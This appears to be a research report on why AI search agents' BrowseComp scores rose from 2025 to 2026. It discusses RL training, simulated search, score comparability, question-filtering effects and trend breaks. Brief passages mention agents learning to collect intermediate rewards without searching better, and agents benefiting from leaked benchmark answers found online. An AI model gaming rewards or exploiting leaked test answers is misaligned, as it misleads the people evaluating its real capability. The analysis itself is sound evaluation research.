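Training will make the model more likely to start again when a candidate does not fit. Now suppose four attempts, one correct and three wrong, opened with a search for a date. Their advantages add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. Opening with a date made no difference to success, so training on this group neither encourages nor discourages it.

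A single group gives a noisy signal, since a successful attempt may include several pointless searches that get the same credit as the useful ones. Over thousands of questions, pointless searches appear about equally often in successes and failures, so their credit mostly cancels out, while the credit for helpful habits accumulates because they appear more often in successes.

Rephrasing a failed query helps because the search would otherwise end with nothing. Checking helps because many wrong answers fit some of the clues. In the invented question about a vet's novel, about six wrong novels fitted any three of the five clues, so an agent that answered as soon as it found a match for three would be right roughly one time in seven. An agent that checked all five would almost always be right, so training would reward the extra checks.

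Training can reinforce backtracking only if the model already backtracks occasionally, which is another reason to start from a capable model or from imitation. Tobin put the general rule as "you get what you optimize for", and the reward is the same whether the model worked out the answer or guessed it, so a lucky guess reinforces whatever steps came before it.

According to Coelho and colleagues, other researchers also object that rewarding only the final answer gives agents no incentive to vary their queries or search efficiently, so their queries may become repetitive as training goes on. One remedy, SmartSearch, scores each query for novelty and usefulness. Such intermediate rewards give the model more frequent feedback, but it may learn to collect them without searching any better.

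Some evidence suggests that trained agents check their work. Li and colleagues found that their agent made several tool calls even on simple questions, in many cases to confirm a first answer with a different source. The version of *REDSearcher* that handles images sometimes kept searching after it had seen the right evidence, apparently because it wasn't confident enough to stop. Neither observation shows how much of this behavior came from RL and how much from imitation.

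### Longer and shorter searches

During RL training, the number of tool calls has risen in some cases and fallen in others, which suggests that RL does not simply teach models to search for longer.

| Agent | What the researchers counted | Start of RL | End of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebExplorer | All tool calls | About 11 | Over 16 |
| REDSearcher | All tool calls | 100.6 | 90.1 |

Both agents became more accurate over the same period. Liu and colleagues see the rise in WebExplorer's tool calls as a sign of more sophisticated search, and point out that accuracy rose too. But the two rising together during one training run doesn't show that the additional calls caused the improvement. During RL, the team also raised the limit on turns from 50 to 75 and then to 100, and the limit on length from 64,000 tokens to 128,000, so the agent had more room to search as training went on.

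REDSearcher's agent started with about nine times as many calls. Its imitation stage had presumably taught it to keep searching, and RL then removed some of the wasted calls, reducing the average by about 10% while accuracy on BrowseComp rose by 2.7 points. For the version that handles images, *REDSearcher* attributes part of a similar decline to a limit of 20 turns during RL, which penalised attempts that ran too long.

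The two results are compatible. When only correct answers are rewarded, training favours whatever search length succeeds most often. An agent that gives up too early gains by continuing, and one that repeats itself gains by using its limited space better. On BrowseComp, persistence means continuing to search while the evidence is incomplete, and a rising number of calls is only a rough sign of it.

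The training environment affects what an agent does as well as how long it continues. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained agents with either a live search engine or a simulated one. In both cases, searches fell from about 5 to about 3.5 per attempt. The number of full pages opened rose from 2.5 to 4.0 in the simulation but fell to 1.5 on the live web. Total calls therefore stayed at about 7.5 in the simulation and fell to about 5 on the live web. The simulated snippets were designed to leave out details, so the agent had to open pages to find them. Real snippets often contained enough to answer the question, and the agent trained on them learned to open fewer pages.

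### Why teams moved to simulated search

RL requires many searches because the model attempts each question several times. Eight attempts with 100 tool calls each take 800 calls for one question. WebExplorer used far fewer calls per attempt, but one pass through its 12,000 RL questions would still take more than a million. Qu and colleagues counted 73.2 million calls over their whole training run.

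On the live web, many of these calls cost money, and all of them take time. Search companies limit how many requests a customer can make, so beyond a certain point, adding processors does not speed up training. Pages fail to load and results change from day to day, so the same actions may succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday, which adds noise to the reward.

Many teams therefore train on a stored copy of part of the web. Qu and colleagues built one with about 32 million pages, where a search takes about 0.15 seconds. *REDSearcher* uses tens of millions of documents and sets three requirements:

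- The tools must work like the real ones.
- The collection must contain all the evidence needed for every question.
- It must also contain enough irrelevant material that finding the evidence is still hard.

*REDSearcher* even disguises the web addresses, because otherwise the agent might learn that the answer is usually on Wikipedia.

Chen and colleagues, who built DR Tulu 2, generate the questions and the collection of pages together. Starting from as few as 100 topics, an agent explores a set of documents and writes questions, each with a way to check the answer. The system then predicts likely searches, runs them on the web once and stores the pages. Chen and colleagues measured how much this saves by comparing it with training on the live web.

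| | Live web | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Search fees | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Average time spent waiting for searches, per attempt | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

That makes searching the simulation about 260 times cheaper and 233 times faster. These figures cover only the searching, not the cost of the processors that run the model.

A cheaper method is to reuse old results. *MTA-Agent* (2026) stores the tool calls made while generating its questions, and their results. In training, a program finds the stored call most similar to the agent's new call and returns its result, or an error if nothing is similar enough. The agent still improved, although it can only get results that an earlier search already returned.

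An agent trained on a copy of the web may do worse on the real one. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) trained two otherwise identical agents, one on a local copy of Wikipedia and one with live Google results. Local training was about 13 times faster, but the agent trained on live results was 1.88 percentage points more accurate on average. Chen and colleagues found no such gap between their simulations and the live web. The two findings may differ because of what the copies contained. When trained on the same questions, Chen and colleagues' agent did better with pages gathered for those questions than with a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.

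These results bear on whether better search tools, rather than training, explain the 2025 jump. An agent that trains on a stored collection and then does well with a live search engine must have learned something that carries over between tools. OpenAI's agent may have done the same, but OpenAI doesn't say in its published account what the agent searched during training.

A better search engine in training doesn't necessarily produce a better agent either. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that agents trained with a weaker search engine were more accurate on the live web and searched more persistently than those trained with a stronger one. A likely reason is that first queries fail more often with a weak search engine, so more of the successful attempts include a rephrased query or a change of direction, which training then reinforces.

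## How far and how fast did scores rise?

With web access, GPT-4o answered 1.9% of BrowseComp questions correctly. By October 2026 the best agent answered 92.1%. The table lists the main results by each system's release month. "Open" marks an open-weight model, one whose trained network anyone can download.

| Release | Developer | System | Tools and setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o | No browsing | 0.6% |
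| May 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o | Browsing | 1.9% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | o1 (full version) | No browsing | 9.9% |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Deep research | Browsing and Python | 51.5% |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | No browsing | Near zero |
| April 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | Research product | 7.6% |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | Browsing and Python | 49.7% |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Browser and terminal | 68.9% |
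| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Browsing, high reasoning effort | 54.9% |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Search tools, tested by Moonshot AI | 24.1% |
| November 2025 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | Up to 300 steps | 60.2% |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Search tools | 37.8% |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | Browsing | 65.8% |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | One agent | 83.7% |
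| April 2026 | Google | Deep Research Max | Research product | 85.9% |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | One agent | 90.4% |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (open) | Old steps condensed at 300,000 tokens | 91.2% |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Best result at any effort setting | 90.8% |
| About September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Best result at any effort setting | 91.5% |
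| October 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Old steps condensed at 200,000 tokens, up to 500 steps | 92.1% |
| November 2026 | Meituan | LongCat-2.5 (open) | Custom harness, up to 1,024 rounds | 91.9% |

Most of these figures come from the developers' own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives Kimi K3's score. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a collection of published results, lists o3, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* leaderboard (2026) copies the scores for Deep Research Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro and LongCat-2.5 from the developers' charts and tables. Collections like these are a poor guide to dates. For example, Wizwand dates ChatGPT agent to November 2025, but OpenAI launched it in July.

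### The pace at OpenAI

Among OpenAI's systems that could browse, the largest gain was 49.6 points, between GPT-4o and deep research, which were released nine months apart. The table includes no browsing agent released between the two, so it can't show how abrupt the rise was.

OpenAI's general-purpose models then improved faster and faster, at least in points. Scores rose 5.2 points in the four months from o3 to GPT-5, or about 1.3 a month. The rate was about 2.7 points a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, and about 3.5 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

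The record for any system, by contrast, rose more slowly over time. It gained about 3.5 points a month between deep research and ChatGPT agent, about 2.1 from there to Claude Opus 4.6, and about 1.3 from there to GPT-5.6 Sol. The two series differ because OpenAI's early records belonged to products it had built for browsing, and its general models took time to catch up. GPT-5 came out a month after ChatGPT agent and scored 14 points lower. GPT-5.2, in December, was still three points behind ChatGPT agent.

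o3 is an exception, since it came within two points of deep research only two months after that product's launch. It would be tempting to read this as a sign that browsing practice hardly mattered. But OpenAI had trained the released version of o3 to use tools as well, so its 49.7% is not the missing score for a reasoning model without such practice.

Since July 2026 the best scores have barely moved, partly because faulty questions probably limit even a perfect agent to around 95%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more computation used for training after pretraining, including large-scale RL. K3.1 Pro scored only 0.9 points higher than K3 on BrowseComp. This small gain is weak evidence of what additional RL can do, because K3 was already so close to the limit and Moonshot also changed when the agent condenses its record.

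### Google and Anthropic were later

For most of 2025, only OpenAI's systems scored above 50%. After OpenAI reported 51.5% for its deep research system, Google's deep research product with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 24.1% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.8%. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the strongest general models of its time, but it trailed OpenAI's deep research by almost 14 points despite coming out nine months later.

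Anthropic and Google then caught up within months. Anthropic's score rose from 24.1% with Sonnet 4.5 to 83.7% with Opus 4.6 in about five months. Google's rose from 37.8% with Gemini 3 Pro to 85.9% with Deep Research Max in about the same time. Each rise was close to or larger than the gap between GPT-4o and OpenAI's deep research.

The late start is some evidence that better base models alone did not raise BrowseComp scores. If they had, Google and Anthropic should have improved roughly in step with OpenAI, since their models were competitive on many other tasks. The delay fits better with the view that an agent needs training or software made for long searches, which OpenAI had first.

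It doesn't show which of the two was missing, though. The 24.1% for Sonnet 4.5 came from Moonshot AI, a competitor with less reason than Anthropic to find the best setup for Claude. DeepSeek-R1's score more than tripled with a more elaborate workflow, and better workflows may also explain some of the rise at Anthropic and Google. The low scores don't mean that RL was absent either, because Anthropic and Google were using RL to train reasoning models in 2025. If RL caused OpenAI's lead, it was probably RL on search tasks in particular.

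### How far behind were open-weight models?

In mid-2025, open-weight models scored close to zero. Li and colleagues reported 2.0% for DeepSeek-R1 without tools that July, and the open agent that Allabadi and colleagues started from in August got none of its 60 test questions right.

By November, several open models were above 40%. Wizwand lists these scores:

| Open-weight model | Score |
|---|---|
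| MiroThinker-v1.0-72B | 47.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 45.1% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 44.0% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | 43.4% |
| MiroThinker-v1.0-30B | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.1% |

Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released the same month, scored 60.2%, well ahead of all of them and ahead of GPT-5. Open models had gone from single digits to above deep research's score in about four months.

One way to estimate the lag is to take a score that a closed system reached and count the months until an open model matched it. Among the systems in the first table, the results are:

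| Score to match | Closed system | First open model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.5% | Deep research, February 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 9 months |
| 83.7% | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 months |
| 90.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About a week |

The first lag falls to seven months if counted from April 2025, when OpenAI published the score. The last lag rises to almost three weeks if counted to the publication of the weights, which Moonshot promised by 27 July when it announced Kimi K3. The last lag may be even longer, because *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* lists 90.1% for GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model. If that figure is right, a closed system had passed 90% some months before Kimi K3.

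The lag was roughly seven to nine months in 2025 and had fallen to somewhere between a week and a few months by mid-2026. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro got the highest score in the table.

These lags probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Leaders near the maximum score can hardly pull further ahead, so other models' scores catch up even if the leaders are still improving at harder research. Moonshot itself wrote that Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance, though it scored higher than both on BrowseComp.

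Small open models also improved a lot. According to LLM Reference, two 35-billion-parameter models, Apex-35B and Ornith-1.5-35B, had reported scores of 69.4% and 67.6% in November 2026, about the same as ChatGPT agent's record from 16 months earlier. Tongyi's 30-billion-parameter model had scored 43.4% the year before.

### Which scores can be compared?

A BrowseComp score measures the performance of a whole system on a particular set of questions. Developers choose the tools, limits and grader, and their choices differ. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard (2026) warns that it ranks plain models alongside models with browsing. Browsing made a small difference for GPT-4o in 2025 but makes a very large one for later agents.

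**One agent or several.** Some developers run a team of agents on each question and combine their findings. OpenAI's Sol Ultra, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, works this way, and LLM Reference lists its result separately from the standard model's 90.4%. The single-agent score is the right one for comparing models, because the team's score measures how well the developer can do by running several searches at once.

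Part of the rise since 2025 may come from longer searches, because a higher limit on each search gives an agent more chances to recover from a bad start. Deep research worked for at most half an hour. Kimi K3.1 Pro could take up to 500 steps, LongCat-2.5 up to 1,024 rounds, and one entry on LLM Reference had a limit of 10 million tokens.

OpenAI's recent tables also list each model's best score across effort settings. Choosing the best of several runs raises the score slightly, even when the settings are equally good.

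**Context management.** During a long search, the record of an agent's steps can grow longer than the model can read at once. One remedy, called compaction, is to summarise older steps once the record reaches a certain length. LongCat-2.5 instead clears the record when it reaches 256,000 tokens. Kimi K3 scored 91.2% with compaction and 90.4% without it. The difference was small only because K3 can read a million tokens at once, and models with lower limits have more to gain.

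Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) confirms that BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the web. An agent that can open those pages has an advantage over one whose developer blocks them. Anthropic corrected its Opus 4.6 score to account for this, but many other reported scores come with no description of what the developer blocked.

Some groups test on a sample of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions because running them all is expensive. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports a cost of $2.03 per question for Kimi K3, which comes to about $2,600 for the full set. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about twice as much, and the Claude models roughly ten times as much. University groups often can't afford this, so Allabadi and colleagues made a subset of 120 questions, using half to develop their agent and half to test it. *BrowseMaster* used 200 random questions.

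Small samples give imprecise scores. If an agent answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Result | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 51.5% of 1,266 questions | ±2.8 points |
| 91% of 1,266 questions | ±1.6 points |
| 30% of 200 questions | ±6.4 points |
| 10% of 60 questions | ±7.6 points |

By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 0.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra, which amounts to about eight questions, is not meaningful. But the gap between GPT-4o and deep research is far too large to be sampling error.

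**Scores can depend on who ran the test.** *BrowseMaster* graded its own answers with a small model called xVerify-9B, but for some competing agents it copied scores from their developers' papers, which may have used different graders and questions. Sources can also give different scores for the same model. Claude Fable 5 has 87.4% in OpenAI's table and 88.0% in Moonshot's, which cites Anthropic. GPT-5.5 has 84.4% in Moonshot's table and 90.1% in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, though the higher figure may be for a version that uses more computation.

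Some models also have no reported BrowseComp score. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has no BrowseComp result for Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers tend to publish the results that suit them, so the table of releases probably leaves out more weak scores than strong ones, especially for 2025.

The safest comparisons are between results from the same developer with little changed except the feature being tested, such as Kimi K3 with and without compaction. Gaps of 20 points or more between full-set, single-agent scores probably also reflect real differences between systems, although the cause may be the harness and not the model. The ranking of systems above 90% is almost no evidence of which is better at research.

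## Was it a break in trend, or an effect of how the questions were chosen?

A rise from 1.9% to 51.5% in nine months looks like a break in trend, but only an earlier trend can show that it was one. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a way to measure such breaks, which the research group developed for a study of the history of technology. It expresses the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate:

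size = (new value − last value) / earlier rate per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention has now taken it to 800. That 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts counts a jump of more than ten years' progress as a discontinuity, and one of more than a hundred years' progress as a large discontinuity. Both are rare. *I. The search for discontinuities*, an update on the same study, covers 37 technological trends and reports ten clear breaks of more than a century, plus five of between ten and a hundred years. The researchers deliberately looked for abrupt cases, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower.

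### Why BrowseComp has no earlier trend

AI Impacts doesn't assess a data point with fewer than two points before it, because there is no earlier rate of progress to compare it with. OpenAI published the BrowseComp scores for deep research and GPT-4o with browsing together in April 2025. Even if the scores are ordered by the systems' release dates, deep research has only one earlier point.

Someone could try to fill the gap by running older models on the questions now. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried something similar when it updated its own test. It re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available (METR, 2026). A test of old models would also use questions that the trainers had picked because models of that period failed on them.

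OpenAI designed BrowseComp so that existing models would score close to zero. This creates a further problem, because AI Impacts treats a first step up from zero separately. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's) gives the example of a new brand of scooter. The first one off the production line takes the number in the world from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress in a single day. AI Impacts also avoided measures that somebody had constructed to contain a jump, but OpenAI didn't design BrowseComp to produce one.

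### What the question filter does to the scores

The trainers kept only questions that both ChatGPT and an early version of deep research had failed to answer. This filter pushed GPT-4o's score towards zero, but it also removed questions that deep research could easily have answered.

The effect can be strong. In an invented example, a chat model has a 0.6 probability of solving each of 500 questions in a pool of 1,000 and no chance of solving the rest, so it scores about 30%. The trainers run it once on every question and drop the roughly 300 it solves. That leaves 200 questions that it can solve but missed and 500 that it can't solve. On a second run, it solves about 120 of these 700, or 17%.

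If the trainers give the model more tries, its score falls further. After k tries, it is

S_k = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4^k / (0.5 × 0.4^k + 0.5)

| Tries before the test | Questions left | Score on the questions left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 1 | 700 | 17% |
| 2 | 580 | 8% |
| 3 | 532 | 4% |

The model is equally capable in every row. A score of 4% after three tries shows mainly that the trainers did their job.

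We can add an agent that is better at searching to see what happens to the gap between two systems. It solves each question in the chat model's half with a probability of 0.9. Of the other 500 questions, it solves 250 with a probability of 0.7 each and 250 with a probability of 0.1 each. Its expected score on the full pool is 65%.

| Questions in the test | Chat model | Agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
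| All 1,000 | 30% | 65% | 35 points |
| The 532 left after the chat model fails three times | 3.6% | 43.0% | 39 points |
| The 303 left after the agent also fails once | 0.6% | 25.7% | 25 points |

Filtering against the chat model alone slightly widens the gap in percentage points. Filtering against the agent as well narrows it, because this removes many questions that the agent could solve. So the filter did not necessarily exaggerate the gap between GPT-4o and deep research, and may even have reduced it. The effect on the ratio between the scores is much clearer, since the agent gets about twice as many questions right as the chat model on the full pool and about 40 times as many after both filters.

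The last row also shows an effect of luck. The agent scores 25.7% when it retries questions it has just failed, without having improved. Likewise, the early version of deep research might have solved, on another try, some of the questions that deep research got right to score 51.5%.

### Evidence from filtering experiments

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this kind of selection on real models. They filtered four language-understanding datasets against each of 18 models in turn. For each filtering model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the text and removed the test questions that most of the classifiers got right. They then tested all the models on the remaining questions.

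All scores fell, and filtering against a stronger model generally produced a harder test. In one dataset, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. Most models scored 80–90% on the full set. After filtering against one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%.

The filtering model and others built on the same pretrained network lost the most. This applies to both sides of the BrowseComp comparison, since GPT-4o was one of the models in the filter and deep research was the successor to another. The ranking of the models also became unstable. On three of the four datasets, the weakest models did slightly better with a stronger filter, possibly because it had removed questions that only the stronger models found easy.

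These were classification tasks for much older models, and a program did the filtering, whereas BrowseComp's trainers could test their questions on the models as they wrote them. Phang and colleagues found the same pattern in two datasets that people had written in that way, though they thought two were too few for a firm conclusion.

Other companies' systems did not do noticeably better than OpenAI's on BrowseComp, as they should have if its filter had hurt only OpenAI's models. In a 60-question test by Allabadi and colleagues, one Anthropic system and one Google system each scored 0%, and neither is named among the models in the filter. With no correct answers in 60, each system's true rate is probably below 5%. The questions were therefore hard for the systems of the time in general, not only for GPT-4o, which the trainers had written them against.

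The filter probably also raised the share of faulty questions. A question with a wrong reference answer passes unless a model makes the same mistake. If the invented pool had contained another 20 such questions, filtering would have raised their share from 2% to 6%. In a related result, Phang and colleagues found that their filter kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. In BrowseComp, faulty questions lower the best agents' scores much more than GPT-4o's.

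### How large was the step in log-odds?

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing a step near zero with a step near the top, because scores can't leave the range from 0% to 100%. Log-odds have no such limits. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has +2.2 and 10% has −2.2. Researchers who combine several tests into one measure of ability often use this scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report by a research group that tracks AI progress, does so in its mathematics index. There, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

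P = σ( a_j (θ_i − b_j) )

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. On a given question, equal gains in ability then produce equal gains in log-odds.

Deep research's score can now be compared with that of a much later system, Claude Opus 5, for which OpenAI lists 90.8%.

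| System | Release | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with browsing | May 2024 | 1.9% | −3.94 |
| Deep research | February 2025 | 51.5% | +0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.8% | +2.29 |

The odds of a correct answer grew about 55-fold in the nine months from GPT-4o to deep research, and about ninefold in the following year and a half, from deep research to Claude Opus 5.

The unusual early pace is clear when the later period is split at two other leading systems, ChatGPT agent (68.9%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (83.7%).

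| Step | Rise in log-odds | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to deep research | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Deep research to ChatGPT agent | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| ChatGPT agent to Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

After February 2025, the scores of these systems rose at a nearly constant rate, though this is easy to miss in percentage points. The rise to deep research's score was more than three times as fast. This difference is the best evidence for a break in trend that BrowseComp itself provides.

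The jump would still be modest. At the later rate of about 1.5 a year, a rise of 4.0 amounts to 2.6 years of progress. The rise took about nine months, so deep research was roughly two years ahead of trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires. However, AI Impacts measures a jump against the rate before it, so if progress was slower before 2025, the jump was worth more years of progress.

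Guessing the earlier rate of progress doesn't help much, because the choice of scale alone can make the jump look either historic or unremarkable. Nobody measured GPT-4's score with a browser, but suppose the model, released in March 2023, would have scored 0.5%. Deep research would then be about 41 years ahead of the earlier trend in percentage points, but 2.7 years ahead in log-odds.

The calculation has other weak points:

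- GPT-4o's 1.9% is only about 24 correct answers. Another 24 would have cut the first rise from 4.0 to 3.3.
- If faulty questions limit even a perfect agent to 95%, measuring each score as a share of 95% increases the later rise from 2.2 to 2.9 and barely changes the first.
- The systems come from different developers and ran in different harnesses. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still gives a later rise of 2.2, but OpenAI changed its own tools and limits over that time too.
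- The later scores are each model's best at any effort setting, and deep research's is not.

The filter matters more than any of these. In the invented example, the gap between the chat model and the agent is 1.5 in log-odds on the full pool, 3.0 after filtering against the chat model and 4.0 after filtering against both. Filtering alone can turn an ordinary gap into one as large as BrowseComp's. The example isn't an estimate of the real effect, which depends on how many tries the trainers gave each model and how the questions varied. But it means the 5.5 in the table is probably too high, by an unknown amount.

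### The other results from the launch

An older or broader test can partly replace the missing series. Similarly, AI Impacts lacked a full record of ship sizes when it studied the Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship, so it reasoned from the record for Royal Navy ships. AI Impacts also argues that if a new technology starts unusually high on an important measure, some broader measure that people already tracked should jump too.

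OpenAI reported two other public tests when it launched deep research. The older one, GAIA, has questions at three levels of difficulty.

| GAIA questions | Best earlier system | Deep research, one attempt | Deep research, consensus of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 67.92% | 74.29% | 78.66% |
| Level 2 | 67.44% | 69.06% | 73.21% |
| Level 3 | 42.31% | 47.60% | 58.03% |
| Average | 63.64% | 67.36% | 72.57% |

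Even on GAIA's hardest questions, those at level 3, the single-attempt score rose by only 5.3 points, although there was plenty of room for a larger gain. A general jump in web research ability might have produced one. But GAIA also tests skills such as understanding images, and many of its questions take far less searching than BrowseComp's, so an improvement confined to very long searches would raise GAIA scores only slightly.

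The second test, Humanity's Last Exam, has more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. GPT-4o scored 3.3%, o1 9.1% and deep research 26.6%. Deep research improved most on o1 in chemistry, the humanities and social sciences, and mathematics. But it had a browser and Python, and the other models in OpenAI's table had neither. The exam also shares two of BrowseComp's problems: it was new, and its makers had discarded questions that leading models could answer.

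| Comparison with deep research | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, from GPT-4o with browsing | 49.6 | 4.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, from GPT-4o without tools | 23.3 | 2.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, from o1 without tools | 17.5 | 1.3 |
| GAIA, from the best earlier system | 3.7 | 0.2 |

The size of the jump depends heavily on which earlier system is used for comparison. It is largest compared with GPT-4o on questions that were included only if GPT-4o failed them, and smallest compared with the best earlier agent. On Humanity's Last Exam, o1 had already made almost half of the gain over GPT-4o, measured in log-odds. On GAIA, another developer's system had already made nearly all of it.

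GPT-4o may have been a poor representative of what was possible in January 2025. OpenAI tested no outside agents on BrowseComp, and a system like the one that led GAIA might have scored well above 1.9%. Allabadi and colleagues found that Anthropic's and Google's systems scored zero, which counts against this, but those are only two systems.

### Did AI progress as a whole speed up?

Several groups have looked for a break in trend in results going back to before 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four measures: its own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale; METR's time horizon; an index of mathematics tests; and an index based on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming.

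For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well it predicted the following months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated this. This makes it harder for a complicated curve to come out best just by fitting noise.

Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML, one of the four. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Other upward-bending curves fit individual measures about as well, so the data don't establish a sharp step.

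In an update based on data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores on its Capabilities Index were rising by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. Its fitted lines for the two groups were about 4.7 points apart in September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. That jump equals roughly nine months of progress at the older rate, and AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity. The change in slope matters more, because it widens the gap by another 8 points every year.

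The slow line may make the contrast look larger than it was, because it starts with an exceptional model and a year of little progress, which make it fairly flat. That model, GPT-4, led the index for about a year according to Epoch AI, while no later model up to mid-2026 led for much more than three months.

The timing also fits poorly with deep research as a turning point. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration of its index to April 2024 and that of METR's series to October 2024. All the estimated dates fall before deep research launched in February 2025. The leading models on Epoch's index around the launch were o1 in December, Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and o3 in April, and all three are within two points of the fitted line for reasoning models. So the index had no second jump when agentic RL reached the public, although an index this broad could miss a jump that affected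 only web research.

METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. The tasks are mostly in software and research. In its 2026 update, METR found these doubling times:

| Models included | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

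Growth in AI agents' time horizons has apparently become faster, but the estimate depends on the tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's older task set and 131 days with the newer one. The software around the model also affects the result. GPT-4o's horizon on the older tasks was 9.2 minutes in one testing system and 6.0 minutes in another.

METR's figures also cover the months of the supposed jump. GPT-4o could handle tasks of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three weeks after deep research, tasks of about an hour. This tenfold gain put Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a year ahead of the 196-day trend. Over the next nine months the horizon grew about fivefold, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Growth was fast both before and after February 2025, and somewhat faster before.

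Web research differs from programming, but METR has also studied other kinds of task. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons on OSWorld and WebArena, two tests of operating computers and websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning but were growing at similar rates. This suggests that agents' ability to use the web was part of a fast general trend, though those tests involve clicking through interfaces rather than finding obscure facts.

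Neither group's results show that RL caused the acceleration. Epoch AI points out that developers began to use more RL, more computation at answer time and long chains of thought within the same few months. The measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and RL is easiest to apply. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and RL training has not focused on that setting. Its steady trend would make sense if RL caused the acceleration elsewhere. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which might be too little to detect a break.

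### Is competition mathematics a clearer case?

In log-odds, scores on the competition mathematics exam rose by 4.2, close to the 4.0 rise on BrowseComp, and over almost the same months. They went from 9.3% with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 87.3% with o3-mini at the end of January 2025.

The mathematics result is easier to interpret. People wrote the exam for students, without checking that GPT-4o would fail, so selection can't explain GPT-4o's low score. The models answer without a search engine or web browser. GPT-4.5, which has a much larger base model, also has a score on the same exam. OpenAI has published o1's accuracy on the exam during RL training, but has not published the equivalent for deep research on BrowseComp. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in its mathematics index, which combines several tests and goes back to before the first reasoning models.

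The mathematics exam also has weaknesses. It has only 30 questions, and its problems and answers had been public for about a year when o3-mini came out. BrowseComp has over 40 times as many questions, and OpenAI had not yet released them when it tested deep research.

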